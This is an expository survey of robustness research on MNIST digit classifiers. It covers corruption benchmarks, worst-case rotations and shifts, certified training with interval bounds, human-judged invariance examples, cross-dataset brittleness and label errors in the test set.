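A network trained on a particular kind of damage classifies digits with that damage almost perfectly. Mu and Gilmer trained their ordinary network further on one corruption at a time and tested it on the same corruption. Mean accuracy rose to 99.15%, and accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.33% to 99.07%. Training on all 31 original corruptions together gave a mean of 97.60%. Both means also include clean digits.

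Such results show that the damaged digits contain enough information for a network to read them. To test whether the network could handle kinds of damage that were not in its training data, Mu and Gilmer also trained it on 30 corruptions and tested it on the one left out. Averaged over all 31 choices, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

The average gain was small, but accuracy on some corruptions changed a lot, in both directions. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.33% to 87.39%, perhaps because the remaining 30 corruptions included shearing, scaling and rotation. Accuracy on striped digits fell from 91.47% to 75.36%, even though the training mix contained fully inverted digits, and accuracy on scaled digits fell from 96.01% to 85.40%. Average accuracy on the 14 MNIST-C corruptions other than shifts fell slightly, so the overall gain depended on shifts.

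Rusak and colleagues got a similar result with a much simpler method. They further trained an already trained network on batches in which half the digits were clean and half had Gaussian noise, a random amount added separately to each pixel. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full range from black to white. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 86.9% to 92.4%, which they reported as the best result on MNIST-C at the time.

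About half of this gain came from fog, where accuracy rose from 50% to 91%. Accuracy on the brightness and zigzag corruptions rose by 10 percentage points each. Accuracy on shifted digits went from 57% to 56%. The noise changes pixel values but leaves every stroke in place, so the network gets no practice with digits in new positions.

Rusak and colleagues then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which learned to produce the independent pixel noise that caused the classifier to make the most errors. The two networks trained against each other. Mean accuracy on MNIST-C was again 92.4%, the same as with well-chosen Gaussian noise.

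The record of 92.4% is a modest improvement. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network had already reached 90.68% with a different design and no noise training, and the ordinary network of Rony's design reached 89.8%. The score also depends on the noise level, which Rusak and colleagues chose by comparing scores on MNIST-C itself, so 92.4% is probably slightly too high.

Noise training also raised accuracy under computed attacks, from 55.8% to 73.6% at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. This budget is a third of the usual one on MNIST, so the result doesn't show that noise training can replace adversarial training. At an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy was 89.2% with noise training and 73.2% for the ordinary network. The L2 attack may have been too weak, since the combined attacks of Schott and colleagues reduced a different ordinary network to 8% at the same budget.

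A classifier can also fail because its training images contain a misleading pattern. In ColoredMNIST, a digit's colour helps to predict its label in the training set, but the link between colour and label changes in the test set. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the training digits are red in one and green in the other. A network that uses only colour scores 90% on these images but 10% on a test set with the colours swapped, although the shapes are just as readable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses ColoredMNIST to compare methods for domain generalization, which means training a model on several related datasets so that it also works on one not used in training.

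### The worst rotation and shift

MNIST-C measures average performance. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, kept to equally ordinary changes but looked for the worst one for each digit. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically. With the image's centre at (0, 0), a rotation by θ followed by a shift of (a, b) moves the pixel at (u, v) to

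(u·cos θ − v·sin θ + a, u·sin θ + v·cos θ + b).

An attacker chooses only three numbers (the rotation angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so trying a whole grid of settings is feasible. Engstrom and colleagues used 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 combinations per digit. They counted a digit as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them. They compared this search with one random setting, the worst of ten random settings, and 200 steps of gradient-based search.

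| Training | Clean | One random setting | Worst of 10 | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.53% | 99.35% | 98.33% | 98.78% | 95.79% |

A single random setting rarely fooled the ordinary network, but nearly three-quarters of the digits had at least one setting that did. The network's failures were concentrated on certain digits. If every digit had been equally vulnerable, accuracy after ten random tries would have been about 55% instead of 73.32%.

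Gradient search was a weaker attack than ten random guesses against both undefended networks, the ordinary one and the one adversarially trained only on pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and shift and found large flat regions on MNIST, where the gradient is little help to an attacker. A tester who relied on gradient search would have put the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 81.23%, when it was at most 1.20%.

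The adversarially trained network was weaker than the ordinary network because it handled shifts worse. Under the worst shift alone, it scored 34.13%, compared with the ordinary network's 89.80%. Under the worst rotation alone, it scored 72.03%, about the same as the ordinary network's 70.98%.

Even in that worst case, the ordinary network scored far above the 56.33% that Mu and Gilmer's network achieved on MNIST-C's shifted digits. Mu and Gilmer's shifts were probably larger than 3 pixels. Engstrom and colleagues' network also averages its final features over the whole image, which should make it less sensitive to a digit's position.

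Robustness to small rotations and shifts was easy to train on MNIST, unlike robustness in several norms at once. Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised accuracy on the full grid from 26.02% to 95.79%. Choosing the most damaging of ten random settings for each training image raised it to 97.32% but took about six times as much computation to train, and also widening the range to 40 degrees and 4 pixels gave 97.88%. Engstrom and colleagues raised this last network's accuracy to 98.47% by taking a majority vote over its predictions for several slightly rotated and shifted copies of each test image. Voting did not help without suitable training, and it lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

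Engstrom and colleagues did not ask people to label the rotated digits, and a 30-degree turn could make a 7 look like a 1. The trained networks' scores suggest that this is rare, since a network could hardly recover the original label of 98% of the digits under every setting if many of them looked like something else.

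## When does an altered digit stop being the same digit?

Anyone who alters a test digit and keeps its old label assumes that people still see the same digit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues checked this with human judges in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Using an image editor, one of the researchers turned most of a sample of MNIST digits into other digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. If a network is provably robust to changes of that size, its answer is guaranteed to stay the same even when the digit has become a different one.

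### How to prove that a label can't change

An attack tries some of the images within a budget, but a proof has to cover all of them. The simplest way is to track ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made this method work well on MNIST. Each range has a centre μ and a half-width r. For a layer that computes weighted sums with weights W and constants b,

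new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| contains the weights without their minus signs.

Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and a budget of 0.1. The pixels can range from 0.7 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.4. One neuron computes

max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

For the original pixels, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The attacker can raise or lower it by at most 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the neuron's output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. With a budget of 0.3, the sum could range from −0.1 to 1.7, and the neuron's output from 0 to 1.7.

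The calculation continues layer by layer up to the ten logits. If the lowest possible logit for the correct digit is above the highest possible logit for every other digit, no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer, and the image counts towards certified accuracy.

The method can fail to certify a digit that is safe. Suppose the neuron above gives the correct digit's logit, and a wrong digit's logit is max(0, x₁ − x₂). With a budget of 0.1, the wrong digit's logit ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. This overlaps the correct digit's range, so the method gives no certificate. But both logits depend on the same pixels, and the correct digit's lead is always x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.2. The method overestimates the danger because it calculates each range separately. With a budget of 0.05, the ranges shrink to 0.65 to 0.95 for the correct digit and 0.4 to 0.6 for the wrong one. They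 no longer overlap, so the method certifies the digit.

Such exaggerations build up over many layers. Exact verifiers avoid them by splitting the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tested an adversarially trained network that kept 93.83% accuracy under strong attacks at a budget of 0.3. Their verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten digits within 1,000 seconds each. They therefore list the network's certified accuracy as about 0%, which reflects the verifier's limits more than the network's robustness.

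Attacks can also miss changes that cause a misclassification. Gowal and colleagues show an 8 that a network still classified correctly after ten runs of 200 PGD steps at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a 2.

### Training for a certificate

Designers can train a network to keep the ranges of its logits narrow. For each training digit, they calculate the worst logits the ranges allow, with the correct digit's logit at the bottom of its range and all the others at the top of theirs, and train the network to lower the loss on those logits. No image within the budget can produce a higher loss than this calculation gives. PGD finds a loss that some image reaches, so the true worst case may be higher than the one it finds.

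The ranges are very wide early in training, so Gowal and colleagues started with a budget of zero and raised it gradually. They reached a certified accuracy of 91.95% at a budget of 0.3. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, added a tighter kind of bound during training and reached 92.98% at 0.3 and 87.94% at 0.4.

Progress since then has been slow. The best network in the comparison by Mao and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 98.52% at a budget of 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3. The same training method kept 94.66% accuracy under attack at 0.3, so the accuracy that can be proved is close to the accuracy that survives attack. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several methods thoroughly and reached 94.00% certified accuracy at 0.3 with an improved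 version of the 2018 approach. They think this kind of training has probably reached its limit on MNIST at that budget, because the methods gave nearly the same results.

Even 94.00% may be slightly too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, results were worse when they chose settings on separate images. They did not repeat this check on MNIST.

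A certificate covers one norm, one budget and the test digits that the verifier checked. It also depends on the assumption that the original digit's label is correct for every image within the budget. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* illustrates the danger of this assumption with a classifier that gives every image the same answer. No change to an image can alter its answer, yet it is useless. Testing on clean digits would expose this classifier, but not one that classifies clean digits well and keeps its answer even when a small change turns one into a different digit.

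### Turning one digit into another

For a digit x that people and a classifier f both label correctly, Tramèr and colleagues call an altered image x* an invariance example if

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

O is the human label. People must still recognise x* as some digit, so a grey square doesn't count. The definition limits the size of the change because otherwise any ordinary 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 would be an invariance example for every 8 it labels correctly.

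To find candidates with few altered pixels, Tramèr and colleagues used the following search:

1. Take the training images with a different label from the original, and make copies rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%.
2. Pick the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
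4. Paste every possible combination of clusters into the original. Use a network trained to generate digits to judge which result looks most like a real digit of its class, and keep that one.

In one example, the original is an 8 and the closest copy is a 3. The pixels that differ form three clusters, which can be changed in eight combinations, but changing one cluster is enough to make a convincing 3. Another combination also works but adds unnecessary pixels at the bottom. Choosing among combinations halved the number of altered pixels on average, and the successful examples changed an average of 25.9 pixels.

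For L-infinity, Tramèr and colleagues chose promising pairs of digits in advance, such as a 1 and a 7, and moved each pixel of the original towards the target digit by up to the full perturbation budget. Neither this search nor their other one uses a classifier. Human labels are expensive, so they wanted one set of images to test many models.

One of the researchers also edited 50 random test digits by hand until each looked to them like a different digit. Software kept the edits within the budget.

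### What 40 judges saw

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The table shows how often the human label of an altered digit differed from the original label.

| Altered digits | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| Search, L0 | 55% |
| Search, L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% |
| Hand-made, L-infinity, 0.3 | 26% |
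| Search, L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% |
| Hand-made, L-infinity, 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues write that they counted a change only if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new label. The L0 figures don't fit this rule, because the 55 changed digits, the 34 on which 70% agreed with the old label and the 18 without a consensus add up to 107 out of 100. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance*, which describes an earlier version of the study, gives the same 55% and 21% but reports that only 48 L0 examples and 14 L-infinity examples at 0.3 met the 70% threshold. The higher figures are probably counts of digits whose most common human label changed, by any margin.

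When the automated search fails to change a digit's human label, a change may still be possible. At 0.4, the search changed the labels of 37% of digits and the researcher editing by hand changed 88%, so the search missed many possible changes. The figures for hand editing may also be too low, since a more skilled person might have succeeded more often.

For hand-made examples, the figure rises surprisingly steeply, from 26% at a budget of 0.3 to 88% at 0.4. A likely reason is that the larger budget reduces the contrast between old and new strokes. At 0.3, an editor can draw a new stroke at a brightness of 0.3 and fade an unwanted one to 0.7, so the old stroke stays more than twice as bright. At 0.4, the brightnesses are 0.4 and 0.6, so the old stroke is only 1.5 times as bright.

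### Which classifiers notice the change?

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the altered digits whose human label had changed. The table shows how often each classifier gave the new human label. All six matched the human label on 99% of clean digits.

| Classifier | L0 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L-infinity, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS, which classifies by redrawing | 58% | 14% | 18% |
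| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Defence against L0 changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |

The undefended network did best in every comparison. Binary ABS had seemed fairly robust at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, with 60% accuracy when scored against the original digits' labels. On the altered images that people read as a different digit, it was right 8% of the time.

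These comparisons rest on few images. The search at 0.3 changed the human label of only 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is seven correct answers. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 partly because a smaller change is less likely to alter any model's answer. More robust models also don't always agree with people less often. Against an attack that could change 25 pixels, Binary ABS kept 63% accuracy and the L2-trained network 40%, yet Binary ABS agreed with people more often on the L0 examples.

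The results also depend on the choice of undefended network. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance*, a different one gave the new human label for only 54% of the L0 examples and none of the L-infinity examples at 0.3. ABS and the L-infinity-trained network did slightly better than it on the L0 examples. The 2020 study used a ResNet-18 instead, so the table compares networks that differ in design as well as training method.

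Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence by training networks of a single design with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, the networks agreed with people less often on the invariance examples, and even budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement.

The excessive stability extended further beyond the training budget than the robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against PGD at 0.3, but it was still worse than the undefended network at detecting when a change of 0.3 or 0.4 had produced a new digit.

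### A correct proof of the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had certified at a budget of 0.4, and they give its certified accuracy as 87%. On all 100 images from the search at that budget, including those whose human label hadn't changed, the network gave the inherited label 96% of the time and the human label 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). Its output matched the human label on 12% of the 50 hand-made digits.

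People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 searched images and in 88% of the hand-made ones, so a classifier that always kept the original labels would have scored 63% and 12%, the same as the tested network. Any network with perfect certified accuracy at 0.4 would have scored just as low, because the certificate guarantees that these edits don't change its answer. The low scores therefore don't point to a flaw in the proof or an unusually bad network.

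A similar calculation suggests that 0.3, still the usual budget for certified accuracy on MNIST, may be too large. The best networks have certified labels for 94% of test digits, but people gave a new label to 26% of a sample of digits after hand edits within 0.3. If both percentages hold for the whole test set, at least 20% of digits fall in both groups. For each of those digits, the network's certified label is wrong for at least one image within the budget. The sample was small, so the 26% could be off by about 12 percentage points.

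Certified accuracy is still meaningful because it rules out every attack within the budget that leaves the digit's identity unchanged. But an increase at 0.3 or 0.4 may come partly from ignoring changes that people would notice, and readers can't tell how much from the number alone.

### Can a better distance solve the problem?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem is using distance to decide which images should share a label. They call a distance aligned with people if every image is closer to all the images people label the same way than to any image they label differently. The usual norms don't meet this condition on MNIST. For example, shifting a digit by one pixel can be a larger change in L-infinity than an edit that turns it into another digit.

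When a distance measure doesn't match human perception, designers face a dilemma in choosing how large a change a classifier should withstand. For a given image x of a digit, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. At least one image farther than ε*(x) from x still looks like the same digit to people. If the classifier is robust only to changes up to ε*(x), an attacker may still fool it with that distant image. If it is robust to larger changes, it must also give its original answer for the nearby image that people read as a different digit.

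Finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Given such a distance, a program could store one example of each digit and give every new image the label of the closest example. It would never be wrong, because an aligned distance always places an image closer to images with the same label than to images with a different one. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

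The argument proves that distance alone can't define correct behaviour on every image, but not that robustness at a small budget must cause invariance errors, since below ε*(x) the classifier should keep its answer anyway. The harm found experimentally from training at budgets under 0.1 therefore needs another explanation.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance* uses an artificial task to show that the two kinds of error can occur in different places. The classifier has to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. It measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. It is still almost always right on random test points.

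An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and move most of its length into the coordinates that the classifier ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now places it on the inner one. An attacker can also stretch a point on the inner sphere along the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier still places it on the inner one. Ordinary adversarial attacks fail on the inner sphere and invariance attacks fail on the outer one, so a tester who used only one kind would miss the errors that the other kind finds.

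### Features that are too robust

A network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still read 98% or more of clean digits correctly. This is partly because MNIST's digits are tidy and nearly black-and-white. Few of them resemble the altered images, so training rarely penalizes a network for ignoring a stroke at a brightness of 0.4.

The network also needs a feature that survives such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. In MNIST, an 8 tends to have a lot of ink, so a high count is a fair sign of an 8. A change of 0.4 barely affects the count or a thresholded digit. But people don't recognise an 8 by its amount of ink, and the count would be of little use for identifying digits in handwriting generally, where pen thickness varies. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. They don't report how well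 this one predicts an 8, or whether any network uses it.

They support the idea with a simplified task that has two labels, + and −. One feature, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. Another feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2.

In the real world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time. Cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which strengthens such accidental correlations. If this lowers k to 1.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

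Suppose a designer trains for robustness to changes of up to 0.6 per feature. An attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, which is only 0.5 from zero, but not the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore scores 95.5% on the cleaned-up data under any such attack, while an attacker can reduce the score of one that uses only x₁ to 0%. Robust training favours x₂, even though reversing x₁ changes the true label and the classifier should change its prediction to match.

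The toy task shows that a cleaned-up dataset can reward a classifier for using the wrong feature. The evidence for MNIST is indirect. Zhang and colleagues' network keeps its certified labels on new test digits, so it must have learned something that predicts the label and survives changes of 0.4, even where those changes would lead people to choose a different label.

### Smaller budgets and more varied training

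The obvious remedy is to use a smaller budget. At 0.1, an editor can add only a very faint stroke, which seems unlikely to turn many clean digits into others, though the study didn't test this. Certified accuracy is therefore easier to interpret at 0.1 than at 0.3. A single budget may still be wrong for part of the test set, because *Exploiting Excessive Invariance* reports that some pairs of digits are easier than others to turn into each other.

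Training with a smaller budget also makes networks worse on larger edits, as the networks trained below 0.1 showed. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also protects against these large ones. Experiments on MNIST by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that it makes models more vulnerable when the large change produces a new digit.

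Another remedy is to break the misleading links in the training data. In the toy task, randomising x₂ would make it useless and force the classifier to rely on x₁. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts an image slightly and then changes its pixels by up to ε. These networks' labels matched people's more often than those of networks trained without rotations and shifts. The networks were also harder to keep robust as ε grew, which is desirable if robustness at large ε depends on misleading features. But at large ε, their labels still matched people's less often than the undefended network's did.

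In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues added invariance examples to the training data. They generated 500 with the search algorithm, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer as the label. They tested classifiers on 100 digits altered with PGD at 0.3 and on the hand-made examples of Tramèr and colleagues. A classifier's answer on a hand-made example counted as right if it matched the human label.

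| Training | Clean | PGD, 0.3 | Hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training alone reduced agreement on the hand-made examples by 22 percentage points, which confirms the trade-off on a matched pair of networks. Adding invariance examples afterwards recovered some of the agreement but removed much of the robustness to PGD. Training on both kinds of example at once gave a better balance, but the network was worse than the ordinary one on hand-made examples and worse than the adversarially trained one against PGD.

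The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network further, its accuracy on clean images was 95.0% with human labels but fell to 7.9% with the labels that the algorithm had supplied.

Small differences in these results mean little because the two robustness tests used about 100 images each. The clean accuracy of 99.9% is also suspiciously high for a single network of this design, for which Mądry and colleagues reported 99.2%. Training was unstable too: the jointly trained network at one point reached 87% against PGD and 76% on the hand-made examples, but its scores then fell. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early to keep such a network, but they chose the stopping point using the test scores, so the network would probably score lower on new digits.

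## What do ambiguous, newly written and machine-generated digits show?

Testers usually give an altered MNIST digit the label of its original. Some harder test sets contain digits with no original in MNIST, because people wrote them for another purpose or a program drew them. If a classifier's output differs from the label of such a digit, the classifier may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the digit may be ambiguous. Only people who look at the image can tell which. In one comparison of programs that search for classifier failures, people could nearly always read the images from two of the programs, but they no longer saw the labelled digit in over 40% of those images.

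### New digits from the same collection

Every classifier gets some ordinary digits wrong, so unaltered handwriting from MNIST's own source serves as a control. Yadav and Bottou released 50,000 rebuilt test digits as part of QMNIST, their reconstruction of MNIST. Nobody had been able to tune a classifier on these digits. The table gives error rates for several classifiers trained on MNIST.

| Classifier | Standard 10,000 digits | Rebuilt 50,000 digits |
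|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Three networks voting | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every classifier did slightly worse on the rebuilt digits, but their ranking hardly changed. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 swapped places, but the difference between them was too small to mean much. The best classifier on the old digits was also the best on the new ones.

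Yadav and Bottou explain why the ranking of classifiers can hold even when their scores change. Suppose one classifier misreads 200 of the 10,000 test digits and another misreads 170. Each error rate has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 percentage points, so the two ranges overlap. But both classifiers read the same digits, so they can be compared on the digits that only one of them misreads. If only the first misreads 40 digits and only the second misreads 10, the difference of 30 is well above the 1.7 × √(40 + 10) ≈ 12 that a 95% test requires.

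QMNIST also records who wrote each digit. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) used these records to assemble 10,000 US postal codes, each in one person's handwriting. A code counts as correct only if the classifier gets all five digits right. The best classifier, a small convolutional network, misread 0.83% of MNIST's test digits and 2.99% of the codes.

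If errors were independent, the network's single-digit error rate would lead it to misread 1 − (1 − 0.0083)⁵ = 4.1% of the codes, which is more than it did. Wagstaff found a similar gap with another classifier and thinks the different mix of digits in postal codes contributed. The choice of writers probably contributed too. Students' digits are harder to classify, and students wrote half of MNIST's test digits but, by Wagstaff's counts, were only about one in seven of the writers available for the codes.

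About half of the misread codes were read as another valid code, so a check against the official list would catch only the other half. Error rates varied by region, from 0% in one to 8% in the Los Angeles area, but regions averaged only about 100 codes each, so chance explains part of that spread. The postal codes are easier to read than real ones in one respect, because Wagstaff joined images of separate digits and the classifiers never had to find where one digit ends and the next begins.

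### Handwriting from other collections

Performance drops much more when the digits come from a different collection. In *On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models*, Seewald (2012) compared MNIST with USPS, which contains digits from envelopes, and DIGITS, which contains digits that students in one of Seewald's courses wrote into a regular grid. Seewald converted both to MNIST's format by rescaling each digit and centring it by its centre of mass, and adjusted the brightness of the DIGITS images. The table gives the error rates of a convolutional network trained on each collection in turn.

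| Training set | MNIST test | USPS test | DIGITS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |
| USPS, 7,291 digits | 4.25% | 3.08% | 27.56% |
| DIGITS, 1,893 digits | 21.43% | 30.0% | 5.73% |

Seewald divided each network's average error on the other two collections by its error on its own collection. The ratio was 7.9 for the MNIST-trained network. No combination of method and training set kept a low error rate when tested on another collection, which Seewald called brittleness.

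The ratio overstates how badly the MNIST-trained network did, because it ignores how hard each collection is. On USPS, that network misclassified 3.48% of the images and the network trained on USPS misclassified 3.08%, a difference of about eight images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people can't recognise a non-negligible fraction of the USPS digits, while they recognise essentially all of MNIST's. But the MNIST-trained network had eight times as many training digits, which may have hidden some of the accuracy it lost by being tested on a different collection.

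Seewald also trained support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest margin they can find, on the directions of the edges in each image. The loss is clearer on DIGITS, where the machine trained on MNIST misread 8.07% of the test images and the one trained on DIGITS misread 3.67%. So for at least 4.4% of the images, the MNIST-trained classifier was wrong and the DIGITS-trained one was right. Illegible writing or wrong labels can't easily explain those errors. Seewald did not ask people to read the digits, so the study doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were on legible images.

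Training on two collections together did not solve the problem either. When tested on the collection left out of training, the best support vector machine misclassified 5.94% of MNIST, 6.58% of USPS and 10.75% of DIGITS. But Seewald cut the larger collection in each pair down to the size of the smaller, so these classifiers trained on more varied but far fewer digits. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of training set size.

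Part of the error comes from how the images were prepared. Seewald's brightness adjustment made the DIGITS images look less like MNIST, yet it cut the MNIST-trained network's error rate by almost a third. The DIGITS images were also 12.5% narrower in proportion, and correcting this raised the error rate almost to its original level. A person reading the digits would hardly notice either change.

### Wrong labels in the MNIST test set

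Even the standard test set contains some labels that people reject. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for them in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They first had a network estimate the probability of each digit for every test image, using a copy trained without that image. An algorithm then estimated how many labels were wrong and picked the 100 images whose stored label seemed least likely compared with another digit.

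Five online workers looked at each of the 100 images. They could choose the stored label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it alone. The results separate the three possible causes of a disagreement fairly well:

- For 85 images, most workers upheld the stored label, so the network's suggestion was wrong.
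- For 10 images, most workers preferred the network's suggestion, so the label was wrong.
- For 3 images, most workers saw neither digit, and for 2 they reached no majority. These images have no clear answer among the choices offered.

Fifteen bad labels in 10,000 is an error rate of 0.15%, compared with 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and 5.83% on ImageNet. The true number for MNIST may be higher, because nobody checked the 9,900 images that the algorithm didn't flag. If the network had learned the same mistake as the person who labeled an image, the error would have gone unnoticed. The 85 upheld labels may also include some ambiguous digits, since three votes out of five were enough to keep a label.

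Fifteen bad labels hardly matter for a classifier with 99% accuracy, which makes 100 errors, but they decide the result for classifiers near the record. A classifier that gave the workers' preferred digit on all ten correctable images would be marked wrong on those ten in the standard test. It could therefore score at most 99.90%, slightly below the 99.91% scored by the nine-network vote of An and colleagues.

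That vote made only nine errors in total, so it must have given the stored label on at least six of the fifteen disputed images. Five of the fifteen have no agreed digit, so on at least one of the other ten it matched a label that most people had rejected in favour of another digit. An and colleagues picked the nine networks by their test scores, which would favour networks that match such labels. Above about 99.8%, a higher score on the standard labels is therefore no evidence that a classifier reads digits better.

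### Digits on which two classifiers disagree

A tester can avoid relying on stored labels by finding images that two classifiers classify differently, because at least one of them must be wrong whatever the image shows. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) made such images from scratch in *Controversial stimuli*, then asked people what they saw.

Suppose the aim is an image that classifier A labels as a 7 and classifier B labels as a 3. Golan and colleagues score each candidate image x with

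score = min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) },

where A(7) is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7, and so on. They adapted every classifier to judge each digit separately, so the ten probabilities need not add up to 1 and a classifier can report two digits or none. If A gives 0.9 to the 7 and 0.1 to the 3, while B gives 0.8 to the 3 and 0.05 to the 7, the four values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and the score is 0.8. If both classifiers saw a 7, B(3) would be low and so would the score.

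The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75 and tried up to five starting points when a search ended with a low score. The method sets no perturbation budget because it doesn't start from an original image whose label must be preserved.

They compared nine MNIST classifiers:

- two versions of a small VGG network, one of which had also trained on pictures that were not digits
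- a capsule network, and a variant that picks the digit whose reconstruction best matches the image
- a predictive coding network, which passes signals back and forth between its layers
- two adversarially trained networks, one for L-infinity and one for L2
- a Gaussian kernel density estimator, which measures how close an image lies to the training images of each digit
- ABS, which classifies by redrawing.

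The nine classifiers form 36 pairs. Thirty people rated 20 images for each pair, 720 in all, along with 100 ordinary MNIST test digits. For every image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. Golan and colleagues then correlated each classifier's probabilities with each person's.

ABS matched people's judgments best over the whole set. The density estimator, the capsule network's reconstruction variant and the L2-trained network came next, and the other five models did significantly worse. When the search generated images to make two ordinary networks disagree, people usually saw no digit in them, although the networks confidently classified them as different digits. Training the small VGG network on pictures without digits did not fix this. When the search generated images to make an ordinary network disagree with ABS, the result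 was almost always a readable digit, and people classified it as ABS did.

Golan and colleagues tested other explanations for ABS's lead. ABS has a separate model for each digit, but ten separate VGG networks did no better than one. Features from a network trained on photographs also performed worse than ABS. ABS still led when the search started from real test digits instead of noise.

The result depends heavily on the kind of image, though. On the 100 ordinary test digits, ABS and the density estimator predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary networks did. ABS's lead comes from the synthetic images, which made up 88% of the set, and is probably due in part to ABS's tendency not to recognize unfamiliar patterns as digits. None of the nine classifiers predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did, so none fully models how people read digits.

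### Digits with two defensible labels

Some digits, such as the blended ones in Ambiguous-MNIST, have no single right answer. Researchers mostly use that set as part of Dirty-MNIST, which mixes it with ordinary MNIST. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes Dirty-MNIST as the main standard for testing the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value.

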